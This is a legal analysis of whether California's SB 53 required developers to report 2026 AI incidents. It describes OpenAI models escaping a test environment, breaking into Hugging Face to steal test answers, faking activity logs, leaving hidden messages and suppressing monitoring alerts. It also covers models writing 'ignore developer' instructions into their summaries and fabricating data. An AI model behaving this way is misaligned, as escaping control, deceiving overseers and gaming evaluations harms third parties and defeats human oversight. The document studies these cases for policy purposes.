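Delaney and colleagues report a longer gap for GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for roughly six months before its 2023 launch. That is long enough to include two quarterly filing dates under today's law. They also think companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help their competitors. If a company never released such a model, it would not owe a transparency report on it. The act would require only the quarterly summaries and reports of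 any critical safety incidents.

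## How the model escapes of 2026 fared under the law

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit flawed software, in an environment it thought was isolated. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to improve their scores.

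About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes. OpenAI had not yet released at least one of the models involved, but its incident duties apply to any frontier model, released or not. Whether it had to report the breach therefore depended on the definition of a critical safety incident.

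### What OpenAI told California, and when

The public disclosure on July 21 was the first that the state certainly received. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not have included Cal OES. Attorney General Rob Bonta later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", as quoted from Politico in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

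The best evidence about Cal OES comes from an August 10 legislative hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the agency's Homeland Security Division, said recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had come to light through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information, but did not say whether the portal had received any.

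Fifteen-day reports are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing. Snow's testimony makes it unlikely that OpenAI had filed one about Hugging Face by August 10.

If the breach was reportable, the deadline had passed by then. OpenAI knew by July 21 at the latest that its models were responsible, so the fifteen-day deadline would have fallen no later than August 5. The fifteen days may have started slightly earlier, but probably not as early as the attack itself. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Under SB 53, a developer that is slow to notice an incident gets a later deadline.

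John Lindsay, who leads OpenAI's strategic security engagement, also testified on August 10. He said he couldn't yet give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the event, and offered to follow up after the company's investigation. He said loss of control has technical and legal meanings, and that OpenAI considers factors such as whether a model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it.

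Lindsay is a cybersecurity specialist and told the committee he was no policy expert, so his answer may not reflect what OpenAI's lawyers thought. But an unfinished investigation doesn't extend the deadline, so OpenAI could have filed a short report by August 5 if it thought the breach might qualify.

### The state's position

Snow told the hearing that the OpenAI event "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

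Neither statement explains how the agency applied the four tests, but the exchange at the hearing suggests that Snow was thinking about the amount of harm. Bauer-Kahan had just referred to the thresholds, and she went on to list them as computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage. Snow didn't correct her, though her list leaves out most of the definition. A single injury is enough for a weight breach or a loss of control to qualify, and deception, which nobody in the exchange mentioned, requires no harm.

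Snow's answer is therefore good evidence of the state's view on harm but much weaker evidence of its view on deception. He also described the agency's position as provisional, saying it was still evaluating the thresholds. After the incidents, he said, the agency had begun briefing developers on what SB 53 requires them to report.

### The tests that require harm

The state was right about harm under at least two of the three tests. A weight breach meets the test only if it results in death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, and the company found no effect on the models it hosts for customers.

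The second test, loss of control, fails for the same reason: the act requires an injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, since they attacked a company it never meant them to target.

Whether the breach caused harm from a catastrophic risk is a slightly closer question. The breach involved two kinds of conduct on the act's list, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the damage was far below the act's $1 billion threshold, even counting whatever Hugging Face spent on its response. According to Xinhua, the company said the attackers accessed five customer datasets but didn't affect any other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages.

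On the narrow reading of "materialization", which is probably the correct one, the harm was too small to qualify. On the wide reading, any harm would qualify if there had been a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that there was, because the same agents might have ended up inside a hospital or a power grid. But these agents were looking for the answers to a test, and it is hard to see how that search could have done a billion dollars' worth of damage.

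No one was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, so the 24-hour disclosure requirement would not have applied even if the breach had been a critical safety incident.

### The deception test

When Arnold and Llerena considered this test in July, they noted that it wasn't clear from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an independent report by METR supplied some of the missing facts. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had given the state's view about two weeks before METR's report.

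#### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

Any tricks the agents used on Hugging Face don't count, because the deception must be against the developer. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the models may have deceived OpenAI by trying to complete its evaluation with stolen information. Submitting stolen answers does mislead the developer about what a model can do, but the deception must also subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and a test score isn't obviously either.

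The faked logs are better evidence, because a developer relies on logs to find out what its models did. OpenAI could reply that there was little monitoring to subvert. An employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its Codex platform, but evaluates models on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default.

That reply is incomplete because the statute covers controls as well as monitoring, and a false log entry can also mislead people who read it later. Lindsay told the hearing that outside firms were helping OpenAI review billions of agent actions to work out what had happened.

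The agents' reason for falsifying the logs matters more. This part of the legal test is satisfied if they did it to keep OpenAI from discovering the break-in. If they did it only so that a grading program would accept their answers, the falsification is again a case of cheating on an evaluation.

#### Whether the evaluation was designed to elicit deception

OpenAI said in its announcement, as quoted by Common Dreams, that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and were being tested "on a benchmark of cyber capabilities". The best argument for applying the exception is that hacking and deception are hard to separate. A competent intruder covers their tracks, so a developer that reduces a model's refusals and asks it to hack is also asking for deceptive techniques.

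This argument probably doesn't bring the faked logs under the exception, which is for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. A locksmith exam is designed to elicit lock-picking, not tampering with the examiner's security cameras, even if a skilled candidate could do that too.

#### Whether catastrophic risk rose

Plenty of evidence suggests that the models were more dangerous than people had realized. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Lindsay testified that it was a real-world example of AI enabling attacks that are autonomous from start to finish. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of OpenAI's safety policy, the models had reached its Critical level for hacking. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether they had.

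The state's best reply is that all this evidence concerns hacking, while the statute requires the model to use deceptive techniques "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception itself therefore has to demonstrate the risk. Forging a few log entries to pass a test may reveal little about the risk of catastrophe, however impressive the model's hacking was. Lindsay also stressed that the test conditions, including the reduced safeguards, didn't represent normal use of the models.

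On the other side, concealment can prolong an attack that could have been contained. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for more than two days without OpenAI noticing. If false records were part of the reason, the deception itself showed that OpenAI's oversight could fail during a serious attack, which is a material increase in risk on any sensible reading.

Outsiders can't tell whether they were. Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined the review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked.

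#### Which side has the better argument

The state's position was reasonable on the facts public on August 10, but the faked logs weaken it considerably. If the agents meant to mislead OpenAI's staff, the facts including the logs probably meet the first four elements of the deception test, while the fifth is uncertain. Because the act says to construe it liberally, the case for a duty to report is then slightly stronger than the case against. A court could still disagree, and none appears to have considered the question.

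Under this theory, the deadline would also be later. If OpenAI first learned about the faked logs on August 26, the day it published its own report on the breach, it had until September 10 to file. It may well have known sooner, since it was investigating the same records.

A fifteen-day report might have added little to what OpenAI published. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53. The required form covers little, which supports her view, but OpenAI chose what to publish and when.

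Cal OES may also have learned of the breach through a quarterly summary. If OpenAI assessed catastrophic risk from internal use after the attack, that assessment belonged in the summary due on October 1 under the default schedule. It is unclear whether a hacking test counts as internal use, but in an assessment prompted by the breach, OpenAI would probably also have considered its everyday use of the same models.

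### OpenAI's disclosures of September 16

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a second group of cases, which OpenAI published voluntarily. It reports no injuries or large-scale damage, so only the deception test could make any of these incidents reportable.

| Incident | Result under the deception test |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into its own summaries of its work, including directions to ignore developer messages. | The closest case. The model may have been trying to subvert a control, but the increase in catastrophic risk is hard to show. |
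| During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. | Probably fails. This is deception about the quality of the work, not a way around controls or monitoring. |
| A model searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and fabricated earnings data that it couldn't find. | Probably fails, for the same reason. |
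| Models uploaded files to public websites in October and January without asking the user. | Fails unless they hid it. The October upload also came before the act took effect. |
| Models working on separate training tasks used an internal system to exchange requests and answers. | Uncertain. They got around a barrier between tasks, but perhaps without deceiving anyone. |
| Cooperating agents put a workbook on a public website, despite instructions to use only local files. | Fails unless they hid it. Disobedience isn't deception. |

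OpenAI cannot rely on the evaluation exception for the cases that arose during training. The main obstacle to calling any of the six cases a critical safety incident is the last element, which requires that the model's behavior demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Inventing an earnings figure is dishonest, but it is little evidence of a greater chance of 50 deaths.

The first case deserves the most attention because an instruction to ignore the developer, once written into a model's summary, could outlast the task that produced it. A model that rereads its own summaries will treat them as a guide to what to do next. OpenAI found more than two dozen affected summaries. If the model had also hidden the instructions from the people supervising it, and had been capable of a major cyberattack, the company would have had a good reason to file a report.

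#### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

With the six incidents, OpenAI announced a procedure for publishing future ones. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin confirm the targets:

- six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure;
- 12 business days for those that need a minor investigation;
- a longer process for larger investigations, which will generally be complex cases involving third parties.

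These targets cover many more events than SB 53 does. OpenAI says its procedure favors transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain, whereas SB 53's deception test requires an incident to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports made under OpenAI's procedure are also public.

Meeting the targets wouldn't guarantee compliance with SB 53, though. Twelve business days always include at least two weekends, so they span at least 16 calendar days. A developer that discovered a critical safety incident on a Monday and published it 12 business days later would be one day past the 15-day deadline for reporting it to Cal OES. Publishing an incident also isn't the same as filing a report with the agency.

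An incident like the Hugging Face breach would probably go on the slowest track, because it was complex and involved a third party. OpenAI says that it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but that security and legal obligations can delay the details. Kai Chen, OpenAI's research lead for alignment, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

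### Escapes outside evaluations

Some of OpenAI's other incidents did not involve hacking tests. The day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, the company disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Booth describes that model as an internal deployment. On September 20, another escape led OpenAI to pause training.

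The evaluation exception doesn't cover these escapes either, but an escape is not reportable in itself. Without an injury, OpenAI would have to report an escape only if the model had also deceived the company in the way the act describes.

The closest match to the deception test may be a discovery that OpenAI reported in early October. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's complaint cites the company's finding that agents deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that suppresses an alert hides something from its developer, and monitoring is one of the two things the deception test protects.

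The statute covers a model that "uses" deceptive techniques, so a finding that agents could disable monitoring isn't enough to require a report unless an agent actually disabled it. If one did so to hide dangerous conduct, OpenAI should have filed a report within 15 days of discovering it.

Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI hadn't previously disclosed it. Mission Local says SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. That is probably right if nobody was hurt, but too few facts are public to rule out deception.

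### Incidents at other developers

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs for anything similar. Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager, told the August 10 hearing that the company had found three cases in which its Claude models got into the systems of real organizations. An outside company running the tests had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. The real organizations had names very similar to those of the tests' invented targets.

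Guru emphasized that Claude hadn't broken out of anything. Claude had been told it had no internet access, and she said the models believed they were still in the exercise. That makes deception unlikely, because a model that attacks the wrong target by mistake isn't trying to mislead its developer. She reported no effect on customer data. SB 53 almost certainly didn't require Anthropic to report these cases.

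One of the models involved wasn't a frontier model, so the act's incident duties couldn't have applied to it even if it had hurt someone. Guru cited it as a reason lawmakers might reconsider the computing threshold.

In an earlier Anthropic case, in April, a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, KQED recounts. The model did so, then reached the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape but not for everything that followed. Nobody was hurt, and the escape is hard to call deceptive because the model announced it to its developer by email.

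Snow also listed Meta among the companies whose systems had gained unauthorized access to real businesses. He called these incidents the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models compromising the live systems of uninvolved parties on their own. He didn't suggest that any of the incidents was reportable.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta began investigating OpenAI in September, and his office served the company with an investigative subpoena on September 30. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading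 and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The suit relies on two older bodies of law: California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Neither Xinhua nor Boone lists a claim under SB 53. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

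Those laws suit the state's case better in some respects. To win on a missed fifteen-day report, Bonta would have to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident, after another state agency had said it fell below the threshold. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. Its ban on "unlawful" practices can also support a claim based on a violation of another statute, so the state could in principle use it to invoke SB 53.

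Some of the allegations closely resemble the deception test. Boone reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If Bonta proves that about particular incidents, OpenAI will find it harder to maintain that none of them involved deception. He would still have to prove the other elements, including the increase in catastrophic risk, before the same facts could show a breach of the reporting duty.

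The complaint also calls the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable", according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also uses the word "foreseeable", but applies it to a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. A company could foresee that its models might hack someone without foreseeing harm on that scale.

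OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the breach, and to stronger safeguards.

An accusation that does rest on SB 53 came from outside the government. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. A large developer can violate the act by breaking a commitment in its framework, even if no incident has occurred.

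According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of those cases. OpenAI didn't have to report any of them to Cal OES unless someone was injured or a model had deceived the company in the way the act describes. If the figures are right, the state learned of more than 50 losses of control by investigating the company.

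## What the state does with the reports, and what happens if none comes

Cal OES must review each fifteen-day report that a developer files. The act doesn't define "review" or set a deadline for it, and it doesn't require the agency to reply, investigate or warn anyone. In the refrigeration example, the developer reports the ammonia leak on Monday, December 14. If an official reads the report that week and does nothing more, Cal OES has done everything that section 22757.13(d) requires.

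Cal OES can choose whether to review reports from the public. Some discretion is sensible, since anyone can use the portal and many people may send complaints unrelated to critical safety incidents. But a report from the public matters most when the developer has filed nothing, so an official short of time should at least check whether the developer has reported the same event.

The duty to review doesn't cover quarterly summaries. Cal OES must give developers a confidential way to send them and must protect them afterward, but the act doesn't require anyone to read them.

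### Who else can see a filing

| | Developer's incident report | Quarterly summary | Covered employee's report to the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state review it? | Yes | The act doesn't require it | The act doesn't require it |
| Can the public request it? | No, it is exempt | No, it is exempt | No, it is exempt |
| Can the state pass it on? | Yes, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies | Probably not as a matter of routine | Yes, to the same recipients |
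| Does it feed into an annual report? | Yes, from Cal OES | No | Yes, from the Attorney General |

The filings are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request a state agency's documents. In the bill's closing findings, the California Legislature said that publishing them could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report about a security flaw that nobody has fixed. The exemption has no end date, though, and the reason for it is weaker once the flaw is fixed.

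The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own report. It applies only to California's records law, so federal rules would determine whether a federal agency could release its copy.

Cal OES or the Attorney General could send the ammonia report to the state's workplace safety agency, for example. Before passing on a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they decide whether to share it. The list of recipients leaves out local governments, so the act gives no clear authority to send the report to the Fresno fire department.

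#### Passing on quarterly summaries

The sharing clause lists incident reports and covered employees' reports, but not quarterly summaries. The next subdivision, on public records, lists all three, which suggests that the Legislature left summaries out of the sharing clause on purpose. The act also requires Cal OES to restrict "any reports related to internal use" to personnel with "a specific need to know the information".

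On the other hand, the act doesn't expressly forbid sharing a summary, and the word "personnel" isn't limited to Cal OES's own staff. An official at another agency dealing with a particular threat might have a specific need to know. The best reading is probably that Cal OES can show such an official a summary but can't routinely forward summaries to the Legislature or the federal government.

Suppose a summary shows that an unreleased model can break into power companies' networks. Cal OES's authority to send that summary to federal cybersecurity officials is doubtful, though it could clearly send them an incident report if the model had caused a critical safety incident. The safest course is to ask the developer to warn those officials directly.

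The same difficulty arises if Cal OES suspects that a summary is false. Only the Attorney General can sue over a false summary, so his lawyers would need to see it. They would have a strong claim to a specific need to know, but the act doesn't set out a procedure for giving them the summary.

### The annual report

Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

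According to the California Assembly analysis, a summer 2025 version of the bill would have had the Attorney General publish a yearly summary of all incident and whistleblower reports. The final act splits that job between two agencies and doesn't expressly require either to publish the result. The yearly incident report may well become public anyway, since its register entry, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a column for a link to each year's report.

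Anonymizing a report is difficult when there are few incidents and few developers. If the ammonia leak were the only incident of the year, a line about an AI agent injuring two refrigeration workers would identify the food company to anyone in Fresno who followed the news. A line stating only that there was one loss-of-control incident would protect the companies, but lawmakers would learn very little from it.

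The first report may not contain any incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, so the best-known AI incident of the year may not appear.

An annual report of zero incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that none took place, that developers failed to discover or report them, or that Cal OES received reports but decided the events didn't qualify, since the annual report covers incidents rather than filings. The agency could resolve much of the ambiguity by adding how many reports it received from developers and from the public, how many it reviewed, and why it rejected any. The act neither requires nor prohibits including this information.

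An incident report can also meet its deadline but arrive too late for the annual report. If a developer discovers an incident on December 20, 2026, its fifteen-day report is due on January 4, 2027, three days after the first annual report. If the developer waits until the deadline, the incident won't appear in the annual figures until January 2028. Cal OES could send the incident report to lawmakers sooner, but it doesn't have to.

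The annual report does not have to include anything from the quarterly summaries, even in anonymized form. Lawmakers may therefore have to decide whether to change the rules on internal use without the evidence the state has been collecting about it.

### Staff and expertise

Cal OES doesn't appear to have published a count of the filings it has received. The best public evidence about its capacity is Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), which sets out the Governor's budget proposals for the fiscal year starting in July 2026. The Governor proposed giving Cal OES two positions and $618,000 a year to set up the channels for incident reports and summaries.

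The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General leads, was expected to receive eight positions and $2.2 million to implement SB 53. The subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both items open, so the final amounts may differ. The administration also noted that the bill's fiscal analysis omitted Cal OES's costs because of late amendments.

Two people could read all the reports. If five large developers each send four summaries a year, the agency will receive 20, plus any incident reports. Judging whether a company's tests would have caught a dangerous model is much harder, and requires someone at the agency who understands how such tests work.

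There are some signs that Cal OES is acquiring this expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, has since moved there from the University of Oxford. The California Legislature's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025) describes a separate project, a guide to sharing information about AI cyberattacks, at the agency's cybersecurity center, which also hosts the SB 53 portal. Cal OES estimated that the project would need two temporary staff with technical knowledge of AI. They could presumably help interpret an SB 53 filing, but it wouldn't be their main job.

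### The limits of Cal OES's powers

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer's systems, test a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. An official can ask questions about a summary, but the company can decline to answer unless another law compels it to.

Nobody else has to check the filings either. Earlier versions of the bill required independent audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

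The act also doesn't let Cal OES order a company to stop using a model, however alarming a report is. The Governor of California presented emergency shutdown authority as a new power when he released his recommendations in November. If a model were endangering people, the agency could alert other authorities and help coordinate the response, as it usually does in a disaster.

The Attorney General is better placed than Cal OES to get information. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, Duball reports, and later sued the company, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Cal OES can pass an incident report to the Attorney General's department, which may be able to demand documents that Cal OES can only request.

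SB 53 authorizes Cal OES to adopt regulations only to designate a federal standard that developers can follow instead of California's incident-reporting rules. The agency doesn't appear to have designated any, and there may be nothing suitable to designate. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, describes federal action as "not forthcoming", and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, also calls federal regulation unlikely. Duball mentions a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump, but Cal OES could designate it only if its reporting standards were about as strict as California's. If Cal OES did designate a federal standard, developers that followed it might report only to federal officials. Their incidents could then be missing from Cal OES's annual report, which covers only incidents that the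 agency has reviewed.

### Penalties for not reporting

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident or send a required summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to false statements and breaches of the company's own framework. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million shortly before the bill passed.

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. Three missing quarterly summaries would most naturally count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. It is less clear whether a report 40 days late is one violation or several.

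The penalty probably covers the 24-hour disclosure, even though the penalty clause refers to failing to "report" an incident and the 24-hour rule uses the word "disclose". The clause covers incidents that a developer must report under section 22757.13, and the 24-hour rule is part of that section, in a subdivision that is entirely about reporting incidents.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, not Cal OES or a local prosecutor. A person injured by the model can't sue for it either, but may still have a claim under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

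#### Smaller developers

Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Suppose a startup with $40 million in revenue trains a frontier model, loses control of it and learns that the model has broken a worker's wrist. The startup must tell Cal OES within 15 days. Failing to report would break the law, but the Attorney General couldn't seek the $1 million penalty. The act also prohibits every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but penalizes only large ones for doing so.

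The Attorney General might be able to sue the startup under the Unfair Competition Law by treating the missing report as an unlawful business practice. The startup could argue that the Legislature deliberately spared smaller companies, but the state could reasonably answer that section 5(c) of the bill preserves remedies under existing law. No court appears to have considered the question.

### Employees who know about an unreported incident

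When a company doesn't file a required report, its own staff are often the people most likely to know. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, a frontier developer can't punish a covered employee for disclosing information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of SB 53 or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk.

The section protects a covered employee who goes to the Attorney General or to a federal authority. It also protects one who tells a superior, or a fellow covered employee whose job allows them to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list Cal OES, so a covered employee who wants this protection is better off going to the Attorney General than using the reporting portal. The Attorney General also has a whistleblower hotline. According to the committee's analysis, his office must refer calls to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity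 confidential during the initial review, so a call about a hidden incident could reach Cal OES.

Telling a colleague can also start the 15-day period, which has probably begun once the news reaches the people responsible for incidents. A large developer must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused.

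An employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order.

Critics think these protections cover too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. The protections exclude contractors, as well as employees whose jobs don't involve the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find a falsified log while fixing something else may not qualify.

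The criticism is strongest for dangers that break no law. If a company fails to report an incident, employees who aren't "covered employees" can still report the violation under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in general who report violations of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to do so. The engineer could therefore report a missing filing under section 1102.5, but wouldn't get the special procedures in section 1107.1.

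A more practical obstacle is that the engineer may not know whether the company has filed a report, because the filings are confidential and colleagues outside the incident team may never see them. The engineer would also need reasonable cause to think that the event was reportable, which is difficult when even specialists disagree about the deception test.

The Attorney General must also produce an anonymized annual report on covered employees' disclosures, starting on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers should read it alongside the Cal OES report, because several complaints about hidden incidents in a year when Cal OES counted none would be a reason to suspect that developers were failing to report.

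## Whether the duties should be wider or faster

Since the model escapes of 2026, critics have argued that SB 53's reporting duties cover too little or work too slowly. Pho reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Newsom should have chosen Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI wants the state to require more monitoring during development, and a state report in November recommended wider incident reporting. The main objections to wider or faster reporting are that the state would receive too many minor reports, that early reports would be wrong, that the filings might leak, and that small companies couldn't afford to comply.

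Lawmakers had several of these alternatives in front of them before SB 53 passed.

### What earlier drafts would have required

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report an AI safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm, but nobody had to be hurt. Examples included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

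Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The legislative analyses of SB 53 quote a long passage of his veto message, in which he criticizes the bill for focusing on the largest models and for applying strict standards to even basic uses. The passage doesn't mention the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline, so the veto is weak evidence that the deadline was unworkable.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 53 on July 16, 2025, and Wiener agreed to amendments that widened the bill's reporting duties. By September 5, lawmakers had narrowed those duties again.

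| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 with the July amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports? | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| General deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are at risk | 72 hours | As soon as practicable, and within 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? | Yes, if the theft raised the risk of severe harm | Yes | Not for the theft alone |
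| Must it report a loss of control that damages only property? | Yes, if the event raised the risk of severe harm | Yes | Only if the damage counts as harm from a catastrophic risk, which probably means more than $1 billion |
| Must it report that a model has reached a danger threshold? | No | Yes, the first time | No |
| Who sees its risk assessments? | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General could ask for full copies | The public, with redactions, for internal use | Cal OES, as confidential summaries for internal use |

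The committee's September analysis gives only one reason for the narrowing, "to address opposition concerns". Its list of changes doesn't include the loss of the danger-threshold trigger, which relied partly on the definition of "dangerous capabilities". The list does show that lawmakers folded that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk.

Even after the changes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further, though the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The drafting history shows what lawmakers were willing to give up to pass a bill, but it contains little evidence that the wider duties would have worked badly.

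### Actual harm or near misses

A harm requirement makes most events easy to classify, since a developer can usually find out whether somebody was injured, and it keeps the number of reports down. The July version would have required developers to report every case in which a model used deception to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior. AI agents now do a large share of the work at some companies, so there could be many such cases, most of them trivial. If Cal OES received 5,000 reports a year about agents that hid small mistakes, its staff could easily overlook a report that an agent had hidden a break-in.

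The drawback is that the state usually learns of a danger only after it has hurt someone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, makes this point. In a passage quoted in the committee's July analysis, the report observes that government monitoring in other fields yields reports of "near misses, and other unforeseen hazards" as well as injuries and equipment failures. The group thought such reports would help companies and regulators learn continuously and coordinate their responses.

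Near misses are especially useful for studying catastrophes because catastrophes are rare. If one happened every 20 years, a state that counted only catastrophes would have almost nothing to learn from in between.

The events of 2026 support this argument. The Governor of California has cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. In the state's view, even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. The law serves that purpose poorly if it misses the most informative events. The report also says California still has to get the government enough information on serious incidents.

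SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, would probably have handled the breach better than SB 53. He has a good case that it would have applied, because OpenAI's controls plainly failed and its models did things nobody had asked them to do. But this isn't certain, because the company would still have had to decide whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm, which is almost as hard to judge as whether it "materially increased catastrophic risk" under SB 53.

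#### How many reports a wider trigger would produce

The worry that Cal OES would receive too many reports is more convincing for deception than for escapes. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents in tests more than 80 times. Even if all of those had happened in one year, and five companies had similar records, Cal OES would have received about 400 reports, or eight a week. A small team could read that many, although it couldn't investigate them all.

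A wider trigger also needs a clear definition. In comments on a different proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the trigger in a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the term "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

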